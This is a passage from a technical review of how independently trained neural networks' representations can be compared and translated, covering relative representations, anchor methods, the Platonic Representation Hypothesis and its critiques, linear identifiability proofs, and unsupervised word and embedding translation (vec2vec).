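The comparison also makes relative representations look worse than they did in Moschella and colleagues' original experiment, which used fewer encoders and a different classifier. On TREC, they scored 36% here, compared with 76% in the original. Direct translation beat even the 76%, but by a much smaller margin.

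The same method can connect text to images. Maiorca and colleagues used 2,000 news articles and their photographs as anchors to fit orthogonal maps between text and image encoders. Some image classifiers sorted news stories by topic better from translated text representations than from photographs, the kind of input they had been trained on. The text presumably contains more information about the topic than the photograph does, so the stitched network could outperform its receiver, as in one of Mai and colleagues' experiments.

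### Going back from similarities to coordinates

Direct translation needs a separate map for every ordered pair of models, so ten models need 90 maps. With relative representations, each of the ten needs only its own anchor vectors. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, kept this advantage while still allowing ordinary decoders. Put the receiver's anchor vectors, each scaled to length 1, in the rows of a matrix A. If y is the receiver's vector for an input, also scaled to length 1, its relative representation is Ay. The sender's relative representation r should be about the same, so

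y ≈ A†r

where A† is the pseudoinverse. The cosines contain no information about length, so the last step gives the result a typical length for the receiver's space. This usually does little harm to a classifier, because lengthening a vector tends to change how confident the prediction is and not which class comes first.

The inverse is unstable if many anchors point in similar directions, because small errors in the similarities then become large errors in y. The remedy is to pick a subset of anchors that are as close to perpendicular as possible, repeat the selection from different random starts, and average the results. In a test on TREC, a few well-separated anchors worked better than many similar ones.

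With this method, the stitched classifiers scored 92% on CIFAR-10 (95% without stitching), 62% on CIFAR-100 (82% without) and 73% on TREC (87% without). In another test, translated sentence vectors had a cosine of 0.97 with the correct English vectors, only slightly above the average cosine of 0.93 between the vectors of different English sentences.

Unequal stretching also causes errors here. In the earlier example, suppose the receiver's space is the sender's with the first axis doubled. The receiver's anchors, scaled to length 1, are still (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inverse therefore returns (0.6, 0.8), but the receiver's real vector points along (0.83, 0.55).

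### Starting from fifteen known pairs

Sometimes only a few matched pairs are available. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, expanded 15 known pairs to 300. They picked 285 more anchors in one space and began with random vectors as their partners in the other. The program then repeated two steps:

1. Compute relative representations with the current anchors, and use them to estimate which item in one collection matches which item in the other.
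2. Adjust the unknown anchor vectors so that the matched items have more similar relative representations.

At the end, it replaced each adjusted vector with the nearest real item.

On the FastText and Word2Vec vectors, the 15 known pairs alone gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.11 to 0.15. The expanded set gave 0.99, slightly more than 300 true pairs did. The procedure chooses anchors that make the two sets of relative representations agree, and the score measures that agreement, so the higher score doesn't mean that the discovered pairs are better translations than the true ones.

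Classification is a more independent test. Cannistraci and colleagues applied an English classifier to Spanish reviews with five possible star ratings. It scored 0.44 with 15 pairs, 0.48 with the expanded set and 0.51 with 300 true pairs. Expanding the set therefore recovered a little over half of the difference between using 15 pairs and using 300 true pairs.

### Captioned images as anchors

Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022), in *ASIF*, scaled the idea up to 1.6 million anchors, each of which is an image with its caption. This connects an image encoder to a text encoder that never saw an image. To choose a caption for a new image, the method works as follows:

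1. Compute the similarity of the new image to all 1.6 million images.
2. Compute the similarity of each candidate caption to all 1.6 million captions.
3. In each of these lists, keep the 800 largest values, set the rest to zero and raise the remaining ones to the eighth power, so that the closest matches count most.
4. Choose the caption whose list is most similar to the image's list.

The name comes from treating the image's list as if it were the list of its ideal caption. If a photograph of a triumphal arch resembles other photographs of arches, a good caption for it should resemble their captions. To classify images, the method uses descriptions of the classes, such as "a photo of a triumphal arch", as the candidate captions.

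ASIF reached 60.9% on ImageNet. CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, reached 68.6% with 400 million captioned images and 31.3% with 15 million. ASIF's score is inflated because its image encoder had been trained on ImageNet's labels and so already separated the classes. With an image encoder that was trained without labels and was also smaller, ASIF reached 53.0%. ASIF's two encoders had also learned from large datasets, including more than a billion sentences, so ASIF reduces only the number of captioned images needed.

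Nothing is trained on the pairs, so adding or deleting one takes effect immediately. The version with the label-free encoder scored 29.4% at sorting satellite photographs into ten classes, and 82.2% after Norelli and colleagues added 100 captioned satellite images. CLIP scored 54.1% without the extra examples. However, the system must store all the anchor vectors and compare each new input with them. Norelli and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP-style training works better when captioned images are plentiful.

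### Repairing cosine similarity

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) addresses unequal stretching. The vectors of many transformers lie in a narrow cone and vary far more in some directions than in others. Cosine similarity is sensitive to both properties, which can differ between models. It also discards length and becomes unreliable for vectors near the origin, where a small disturbance can change the direction completely.

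Their replacement is the whitened inner product,

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ cancels the stretching. If the space changes by any invertible affine map, x → Mx + c, then Σ becomes MΣMᵀ and

(M(x − μ))ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

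so the similarity stays the same. In the earlier example, suppose that μ = 0 and Σ = I before the stretch. The two similarities are then 3 and 4. Doubling the first axis changes Σ to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and the similarities are 6·2/4 = 3 and 4·1/1 = 4, as before. Length also survives, since (6, 8) would give 6 and 8 in the original space, whereas its cosines are identical to those of (3, 4). In practice, Svendsen and colleagues adjust Σ slightly to keep the inverse stable, so the invariance is only approximate.

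They also replaced the random anchors with learned ones. Each anchor is a weighted average of many example vectors, with the same weights in every model. Averaging reduces the effect of any one example that a model represents unusually, and training spreads the anchors over the space.

With 300 anchors, the results were much closer to those of unstitched classifiers:

| Encoder | Classifier trained on | Encoder's own classifier | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened |
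|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | RexNet, a convolutional network | 93.2% | 77.7% | 91.6% |
| RexNet | ViT-B | 81.6% | 53.1% | 78.3% |
| French | English | 93.8% | 68.6% | 92.0% |
| English | French | 90.3% | 75.9% | 88.2% |

The image task is to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 groups, and the language task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Svendsen and colleagues excluded the test encoder when they learned the anchor weights.

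Both changes were necessary. Whitening with random anchors often did worse than the original method, and learned anchors with cosine similarity did about the same as random ones.

The largest improvement came with small language models. Svendsen and colleagues took the last token's vector for sentences generated from templates, and checked whether a sentence's relative representation in one model was closest to that of the same sentence in another. The original method succeeded at most 10% of the time, and usually less than 2%, while the new one succeeded between 82% and 96% of the time across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma. This tests geometric, not functional, similarity, because no model had to continue the text from another model's vectors.

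The whitened version also supports a weaker conclusion about the models, because two spaces whose whitened relative representations agree may still differ by any invertible affine map. Agreement between cosine-based relative representations means that the two spaces have similar angles.

### The limits of anchors

A single anchor is too few. With only the anchor (1, 0), the vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both get a similarity of 0.6. In general, recovering the direction of a vector in d dimensions requires at least d linearly independent anchors, and even then its length is lost. With 300 anchors, relative representations preserved much, but not all, of the geometry of the word vectors. According to the thesis, the similarities between pairs of words before and after the conversion had a correlation of 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for Word2Vec.

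With frozen image encoders, Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added anchors. On CIFAR-100, the classifier trained on RexNet scored 53% to 60% with other encoders, while RexNet's vectors worked well with classifiers trained on the other encoders. RexNet was the only encoder with more dimensions than anchors, and they suspected that a shortage of anchors caused the classifier's poor results. But Svendsen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they ran the original method with 300 anchors. The classifier trained on RexNet scored 71% to 78% with other encoders, and RexNet's vectors scored 53% to 57% with other classifiers. The number of anchors alone is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results.

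The choice of anchors does not matter much, provided that they are varied. In the word-vector test, random words did about as well as words chosen to cover the space evenly. Choosing only from the most frequent words lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.94 to 0.84 in one direction.

Zero-shot stitching has no trained stitch that could learn the task by itself, but it might still work between networks that rely on different cues. Suppose the anchors are Smith and colleagues' coloured digits, in which colour and shape always indicate the same class. A network that uses only colour and one that uses only shape could both place a new image closest to the anchors of its class, so a decoder trained on one might work with the other. Most of the classification experiments also cut the network after the encoder's last layer, so they show little about whether the middle layers of separate models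 are interchangeable.

All these methods require running both encoders on some inputs that are known to correspond. The better results often need many more pairs than the number of anchors suggests. Svendsen and colleagues' 300 learned anchors are averages over a larger set of shared examples, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 levelled off only when that set reached about 5,000 to 10,000 examples. With that many pairs, a researcher could also fit an affine map directly, but their experiments don't include that comparison. Cannistraci and colleagues reduced the requirement to 15 pairs and left removing it altogether to future research. Later methods attempt this by matching the shapes of the two collections of representations.

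## How much geometry independently trained models share

If two models arrange the same inputs in the same shape, a program could match their vectors by fitting one shape onto the other, without being given any matched pairs. Researchers disagree about how similar the shapes are, in large part because they measure similarity differently and require different levels of precision in the match.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

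*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either one increasingly represent the reality that produced both.

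Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why independently trained models develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general models are less likely to differ. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which would keep large models from each fitting the data in a different, complicated way.

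Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did. They then compared language models with vision models on images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images. Longer, more detailed captions also increased the similarity.

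They add a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. A contrastive learner gives a high dot product to observations that tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, its vectors satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b together and c is a constant. If each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same one, the images and the sentences have the same co-occurrence statistics. Separate learners for images and text would then arrive at the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

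Huh and colleagues suggest that two models can align only as far as their inputs contain the same information. Real images and captions contain partly different information. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured similarity by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, find the k closest other inputs in model A, N_A(i), and in model B, N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

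overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose three models each place six inputs on a line:

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Horse | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Car | 20 | 20 | −3 |
| Van | 21 | 23 | −4 |
| Truck | 23 | 21 | −6 |

With k = 1, A and B have an overlap of 0 because every input has a different nearest neighbour in the two models. The cat's, for example, is the dog in A and the horse in B. Their CKA is still 0.97, because both models put the animals far from the vehicles. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in A and C, so their overlap is 1, but the distant horse in C reduces their CKA to 0.18.

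The overlap also depends on k. With k = 2, the overlap between A and B rises from 0 to 1, since each animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals. A larger k, relative to the number of inputs, tests whether models agree on broad groups rather than fine distinctions.

The highest score between a language model and a vision model in Huh and colleagues' main comparison was 0.16, with k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 image–caption pairs. On average, the two models shared fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1), or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

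### Shuffling the inputs to find the chance level

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that part of the apparent convergence comes from the way similarity scores behave in large models. They corrected the scores in four steps:

1. Compute the score s with each image paired with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that any remaining similarity is due to chance, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times.
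3. Pool all these scores, including s, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of them exceed.
4. Report max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 ), which is 0 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match.

This correction matters more for CKA than for neighbour overlap. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for every model, while that of CKA grows with the width of the layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA over all shuffles as

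√(r_A r_B) / (n − 1)

where r is a layer's effective dimension, which is lower than its number of units if the vectors vary mostly in a few directions. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.10 by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 400 would score 0.39. A wider model can therefore look more similar to another model without sharing anything more with it.

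Searching over layers also inflates the scores. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 24-layer models give 576, so deeper models tend to get a higher top score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeating the whole search after each shuffle and recording the highest score.

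They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the distance left after the best Procrustes rotation, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Video models gave similar results, although small video models aligned poorly with language models of any size.

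A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after the correction. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

### Larger collections require finer agreement

Even local similarity can be coarse when the collection is small. Among 1,024 varied Wikipedia images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 test pairs but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell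 from 0.058 to 0.001.

In a large collection, the vision model and the language model both find better neighbours, but they may match items on different features. In Koepke and colleagues' illustration, the vision model retrieves a car in the same pose, while the language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the two models' neighbours stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was set to 1% of the collection's size and so grew with it. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the items within each category differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not remove the difference.

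Shi and colleagues object that the fall in neighbour overlap in larger collections is at least partly a change of scale. An item's tenth-nearest neighbour is closer in a larger collection, so the test becomes stricter if the number of neighbours stays fixed. They measured the overlap in collections of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling in size reduced it by about a third for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random seed, whereas chance overlap would halve.

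These results support Koepke and colleagues' main point, because two models with the same geometry would agree at every scale. The two groups differ only in that Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement between models of the same modality as the collection grew, while Shi and colleagues found a moderate decline for vision models. The important result for translation is that separate training runs of one language model share far more fine structure than an image model and a text model do.

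### Links without distances

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. It built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that the two models' trees had in common.

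They also made versions of both measures that take distances into account. Each shared link receives the weight

w = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / t )

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. With t = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other counts half. With t = 0.01, a difference of just 1% reduces its weight to 0.37.

After calibration, agreement on links rose with model capability for both the local and global measures. Stricter distance requirements weakened the agreement and flattened the trend for both. You et al. conclude that models converge on both global structure and local neighbourhoods, but much less on distances.

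The spanning tree is used as a global test, but it mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test with k = 1. If no two distances are equal, the tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but they could not establish that the match improved with model size.

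They also examined why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. In theory, one model's distances could be a consistently stretched version of the other's, with the same order but different sizes. Shi and colleagues proved that two contrastive training objectives produce exactly this difference in an idealised model with enough data. But in real vision–language pairs, allowing for any such stretching explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit. Most of the disagreement was about which pairs of inputs are close and which are distant.

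### Why global convergence is still an open question

Shi and colleagues also challenge the evidence against global convergence. When Gröger and colleagues search over layers, the layer pair with the highest chance score tends to determine the threshold τ, but that pair may not have the highest real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.20/0.90 = 0.22. A larger model has a best score of 0.35, but one of its layers has a very high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.15/0.80 = 0.19. The larger model looks less aligned, even though the layer that raised the threshold may not have contributed to its best score.

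They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA, where 1 means that the score always rises with size and −1 that it always falls:

| Family | Highest score over layers | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in the three families whose chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score. It survived in Pythia, where the chance level rose more slowly than the raw score. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families.

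This weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't establish that it occurs. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this test, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the trend for BLOOMZ's middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Calibration, by contrast, hardly affects the neighbour trend.

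### Shared structure and shared reality

Even close agreement between models would not show that they are recovering the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment scores cannot establish what a vector represents. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state normally occurs when a dog is present but also when a horse appears in poor light, we cannot tell from correlation alone whether it represents "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Even if two models shared this state and its position relative to all the others, we still could not tell which it represents. Landau and Keren suggest studying what later parts of the model use the state for.

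In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that models of text, images, sound and brain activity share a geometry, but reject the Platonic explanation. The shared structure might come from the embedding algorithms, how human brains process information, or the environments people live in. People chose which photographs to take and what to write about them, so the images and text already have a common source. Translation between models needs only the shared structure, whatever its origin.

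### When two models must agree up to a linear map

The evidence so far comes from measuring trained models. Under strict conditions, it is possible to prove that two models must have matching representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that compute the probability of an output y, such as a class or the next token, as

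p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the network's final vector for the input x, with M entries, and g(y) is the output head's vector for y. Suppose a second model, with f* and g*, gives exactly the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of one output by that of another cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

(g(y₁) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g*(y₁) − g*(y₀))·f*(x)

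Choose M different pairs of outputs and put the differences between their vectors in the columns of two matrices, L and L*. The M equations then become

Lᵀ f(x) = L*ᵀ f*(x)

If both matrices are invertible, f*(x) = (L*ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x). The same matrix works for every input, so a linear map converts one model's final vectors exactly into the other's.

The proof depends on three assumptions: the models give identical probabilities, both compute those probabilities in this form, and the outputs are varied enough to make L and L* invertible. The last assumption requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 small has enough, with 50,257 tokens and 768-dimensional vectors, but a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has only ten classes for its 512-dimensional final vectors.

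Models trained on different data generally give different probabilities, so the first assumption fails. Models with different tokenizers don't have the same set of outputs. The theorem can still hold for models with different architectures, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network computes f(x). But if the final vectors have different numbers of dimensions, no invertible matrix can connect them. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, where most of the stitches in this report join two networks.

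### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real models never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map connects their representations.

Two classifiers can have very different geometries even when the KL divergence between their outputs is small, because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. If one classifier assigns 99.9% probability to an image showing a cat, the other classes share the remaining 0.1%. A second classifier could rank those classes quite differently with almost no effect on the divergence. But the ranking depends on where the image's vector lies relative to the vectors of those classes.

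Nielsen and colleagues built a pair of image classifiers by rearranging the class vectors and moving each image's vector along with its class. They then made both models more confident by lengthening the class vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map connects two sets of vectors, stayed at or below 0.001.

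Something similar happened in ordinary training. Among ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final vectors, two had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The canonical correlation was only 0.55. Equally good models can therefore have different geometries, but these two did not have nearly equal outputs, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

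To guarantee similar representations, Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities, so unlikely outputs count too. If two models are within ε of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means unrelated. The guarantee is therefore useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). This limit is 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 networks, but their distance was about 1.55. For a model with 768-dimensional vectors, the limit would be about 0.00065.

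Similar representations may still be common in practice, because the solutions that training finds are not a random sample of the possible ones. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on simple artificial data, wider networks were closer by the strict measure and had more similar representations. Shi and colleagues found that similarity can also depend on the training method. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of linear autoencoders agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

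### From similar geometry to a working stitch

If two representations are similar enough, a stitch between them has to work. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove this for linear stitches and tasks scored by squared error. Their bound can be written compactly as

E_stitched ≤ (√E + κ√A)²

where E is the receiver's own error and A is the mean squared error that remains after the best linear direct matching. The factor κ limits how much the receiver's later layers can enlarge a difference between two vectors.

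The best linear map leaves an average squared error of A at the cut, which the later layers can turn into a squared difference of at most κ²A at the output. Adding that difference to the receiver's own error gives the bound. Insulla and colleagues express A through the overlap between the main directions of the two spaces. This overlap is closely related to kernel alignment, which is CKA without subtracting the averages.

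Suppose E = 0.04 and A = 0.01. If κ = 1, the stitched network's error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. If κ = 10, the bound rises to (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44, which may be useless. Deep networks can amplify errors strongly, as they did after Mai and colleagues' early cuts, so a geometric mismatch that is harmless at one cut can ruin the stitched network at another.

A stitch can succeed even if A is large, because the receiver's output may not depend on the directions in which the vectors differ. Insulla and colleagues also prove that if only a linear layer remains after the cut, the best linear stitch has exactly the same error as the sender, which generalizes the earlier point about the birdsong network.

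### What each kind of shared geometry would permit

Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that image and text models share enough structure to match broad categories between them. Suppose one model encodes 10,000 photographs and another encodes their captions, but the record of which caption belongs to which photograph is lost. Even if the models share only broad categories, a program could match the group of animal photographs to the group of animal captions.

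Finding the right caption for each photograph is much harder. The two models would have to represent the small differences between one dog and another in the same way, and image and text models mostly don't. Matching works better between two models trained on the same kind of data. If the distances between items were identical in both models and the arrangement had no symmetries, only one rotation or reflection would fit one collection onto the other, and it would match every item correctly. With real models the fit is approximate, and CKA can help predict whether matching without pairs will succeed.

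Two models may stitch together well even if the overall geometry of their representations differs too much to match without paired examples. The stitch must then be learned from paired examples or by training on the task.

The translator vec2vec tests a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which text embedding models share enough structure for a program to learn to translate between their embeddings without any paired embeddings of the same text.

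## vec2vec: translating embeddings by adversarial training

vec2vec adapts a method for translating words without a dictionary. Word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that these vectors form similar arrangements in different languages, even in English and Vietnamese, and they used 5,000 known word pairs to fit a linear map between languages. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found such a map without any known pairs.

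### Translating words without a dictionary

Conneau and colleagues started with 300-dimensional vectors for the 200,000 most frequent words in each language, trained on that language's Wikipedia. The map W is a 300×300 matrix. In the first stage, W trains against a discriminator, a small classifier that receives one vector at a time and estimates whether it is a mapped source word or a real target word. If Wx_i are the mapped source vectors and y_j the target vectors, the discriminator minimises

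−(1/n) Σ_i log P(source | Wx_i) − (1/m) Σ_j log P(target | y_j)

and W minimises the same expression with the two labels swapped. When the discriminator can do no better than guess, the mapped cloud of words has about the same shape and position as the target cloud. Conneau and colleagues also tried a simpler method that matched only the first two moments of the two clouds (roughly, their averages and covariances), but it didn't work.

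A small correction after each step keeps W close to an orthogonal map:

W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

If W stretches some direction by a factor s, the correction changes the factor to (1 + β)s − βs³, which is closer to 1. A factor of 1.1 becomes about 1.098, and a factor of 0.9 becomes about 0.902.

The second stage refines the map. The program takes the most frequent words, whose vectors are the most reliable, and pairs those that are each other's nearest neighbours after mapping. It uses these pairs as a dictionary to compute the best rotation with the Procrustes formula.

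Some vectors, called hubs, are close to a great many others and so turn up as the nearest neighbour far too often. To correct for this, Conneau and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where r is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.70 with the mapped word and an r of 0.65, while the right translation has a cosine of 0.65 and an r of 0.45. Leaving out r(Wx), which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.75 and the right translation scores 0.85.

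Without known pairs, researchers can't measure a map's accuracy, so they need another way to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Conneau and colleagues translated the 10,000 most frequent words and scored each map by the average cosine similarity between each mapped word and its presumed translation, which closely followed the true accuracy. *Multi-Adversarial Learning for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (2020) describes a procedure that trains ten maps from random starting points and refines only the best.

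The table shows how often the top-ranked word was a correct translation from English:

| Target language | Adversarial stage only | After refinement | Fitted on 5,000 known words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.7% | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 70.1% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 37.2% | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 23.4% | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 18.6% | 28.2% | 29.3% |

### When two languages have different shapes

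In 2018, Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić objected that this method works only if the two languages' spaces are approximately isomorphic, meaning that they have nearly the same shape.

Conneau and colleagues' results are consistent with this objection. Accuracy is much lower for Russian and Chinese than for Spanish even when the program is given 5,000 pairs, which suggests that no rotation fits these languages to English as well. Removing the given pairs lowers accuracy by another 8 to 10 points for Russian and Chinese, but does not lower it for Spanish or German. A poor fit therefore seems to do more harm when the program also has to find the pairs. Another likely cause of the low scores for Esperanto is a test dictionary that does not account for words with several meanings.

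Accuracy also depends on the text used to train the vectors. From English to Italian, the unsupervised method scored 66.2% with vectors trained on Wikipedia and 45.1% with older vectors trained on other web text. The supervised method improved by a similar amount, and Conneau and colleagues attribute only about two points of that gain to the better algorithm used to train the Wikipedia vectors. They suggest that Wikipedias in different languages use words in similar combinations, so their vectors are arranged similarly.

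### From words to whole texts

In word translation, most frequent words have a counterpart in the other collection, because two languages have words for mostly the same things. The refinement stage needs these counterparts to find correct pairs. But two collections of sentences or documents may have no texts in common, in which case the translator can't pick an existing vector and has to produce the one the target model would have given the text.

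*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where someone obtains a database of embeddings without the texts. An unknown model M₁ turned each hidden document d_i into a vector u_i = M₁(d_i). The person can't run M₁ and doesn't know its design or training data, but they know that the documents are, for example, English text, and they can run a different model, M₂, on any texts they like. The goal is to find a function F for which F(u_i) is close to v_i = M₂(d_i), the vector M₂ would have given the hidden document. Methods for extracting information from M₂'s embeddings could then work on the translated vectors.

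This rules out direct matching and anchors, even the 15 known pairs from which Cannistraci and colleagues started.

### Adapters, a shared backbone and discriminators

vec2vec sends every embedding through three small neural networks in turn. An input adapter (A₁ for the first model, A₂ for the second) converts the embedding to a common format. A shared backbone, T, processes vectors from both models and outputs a latent vector. An output adapter, B₁ or B₂, then converts the latent vector into one model's embedding space. Combining these parts gives four functions:

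F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ translates from model 1 to model 2

F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ translates from model 2 to model 1

R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁ returns a model 1 embedding to its own space

R₂ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₂ does the same for model 2

The adapters allow the two models' embeddings to have different dimensions. Training also uses four discriminators. Two compare translated embeddings with real ones, one in each output space, and the other two work on the latent vectors, to make those from the two models indistinguishable.

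All these networks are nonlinear, so vec2vec's success doesn't show that the two spaces differ by a rotation, as the success of an orthogonal map would. But there is less reason than usual to worry that a flexible map might match spaces that share little structure. Training uses no matched pairs of vectors, so a translator that places new texts correctly must have learned the correspondence from the structure of the two sets of vectors.

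### What each loss prevents

The adversarial loss makes the translated embeddings collectively resemble the target model's real embeddings, but it doesn't ensure that each text is mapped to the correct embedding. Jha and colleagues therefore added three further losses.

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between an embedding x and R₁(x), and likewise for model 2. It prevents the adapters and the backbone from discarding information needed to rebuild the embedding.

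The cycle-consistency loss translates an embedding to the other space and back, and penalises the squared distance from the start:

E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

It prevents the translator from sending many different texts to the same plausible vector, because nothing could then recover the originals.

The third loss, vector space preservation, compares pairwise similarities before and after translation. For a batch of B embeddings u_i from model 1 and B embeddings v_i from model 2, it is

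(1/B) Σ_i Σ_j [ (u_i·u_j − F₁(u_i)·F₁(u_j))² + (v_i·v_j − F₂(v_i)·F₂(v_j))² ]

Each term compares the similarity between two embeddings with the similarity between their translations. Comparing similarities across the two models' batches would be meaningless because the i-th texts in the two batches are unrelated.

A small example shows why vec2vec needs more than one of these losses. Suppose each model places texts on a circle, with equal numbers about cooking, baking and tax law. Model 1 puts the three topics at 0°, 30° and 120°. Model 2 has the same arrangement turned by 90°, so a correct translation from Model 1 to Model 2 puts them at 90°, 120° and 210°.

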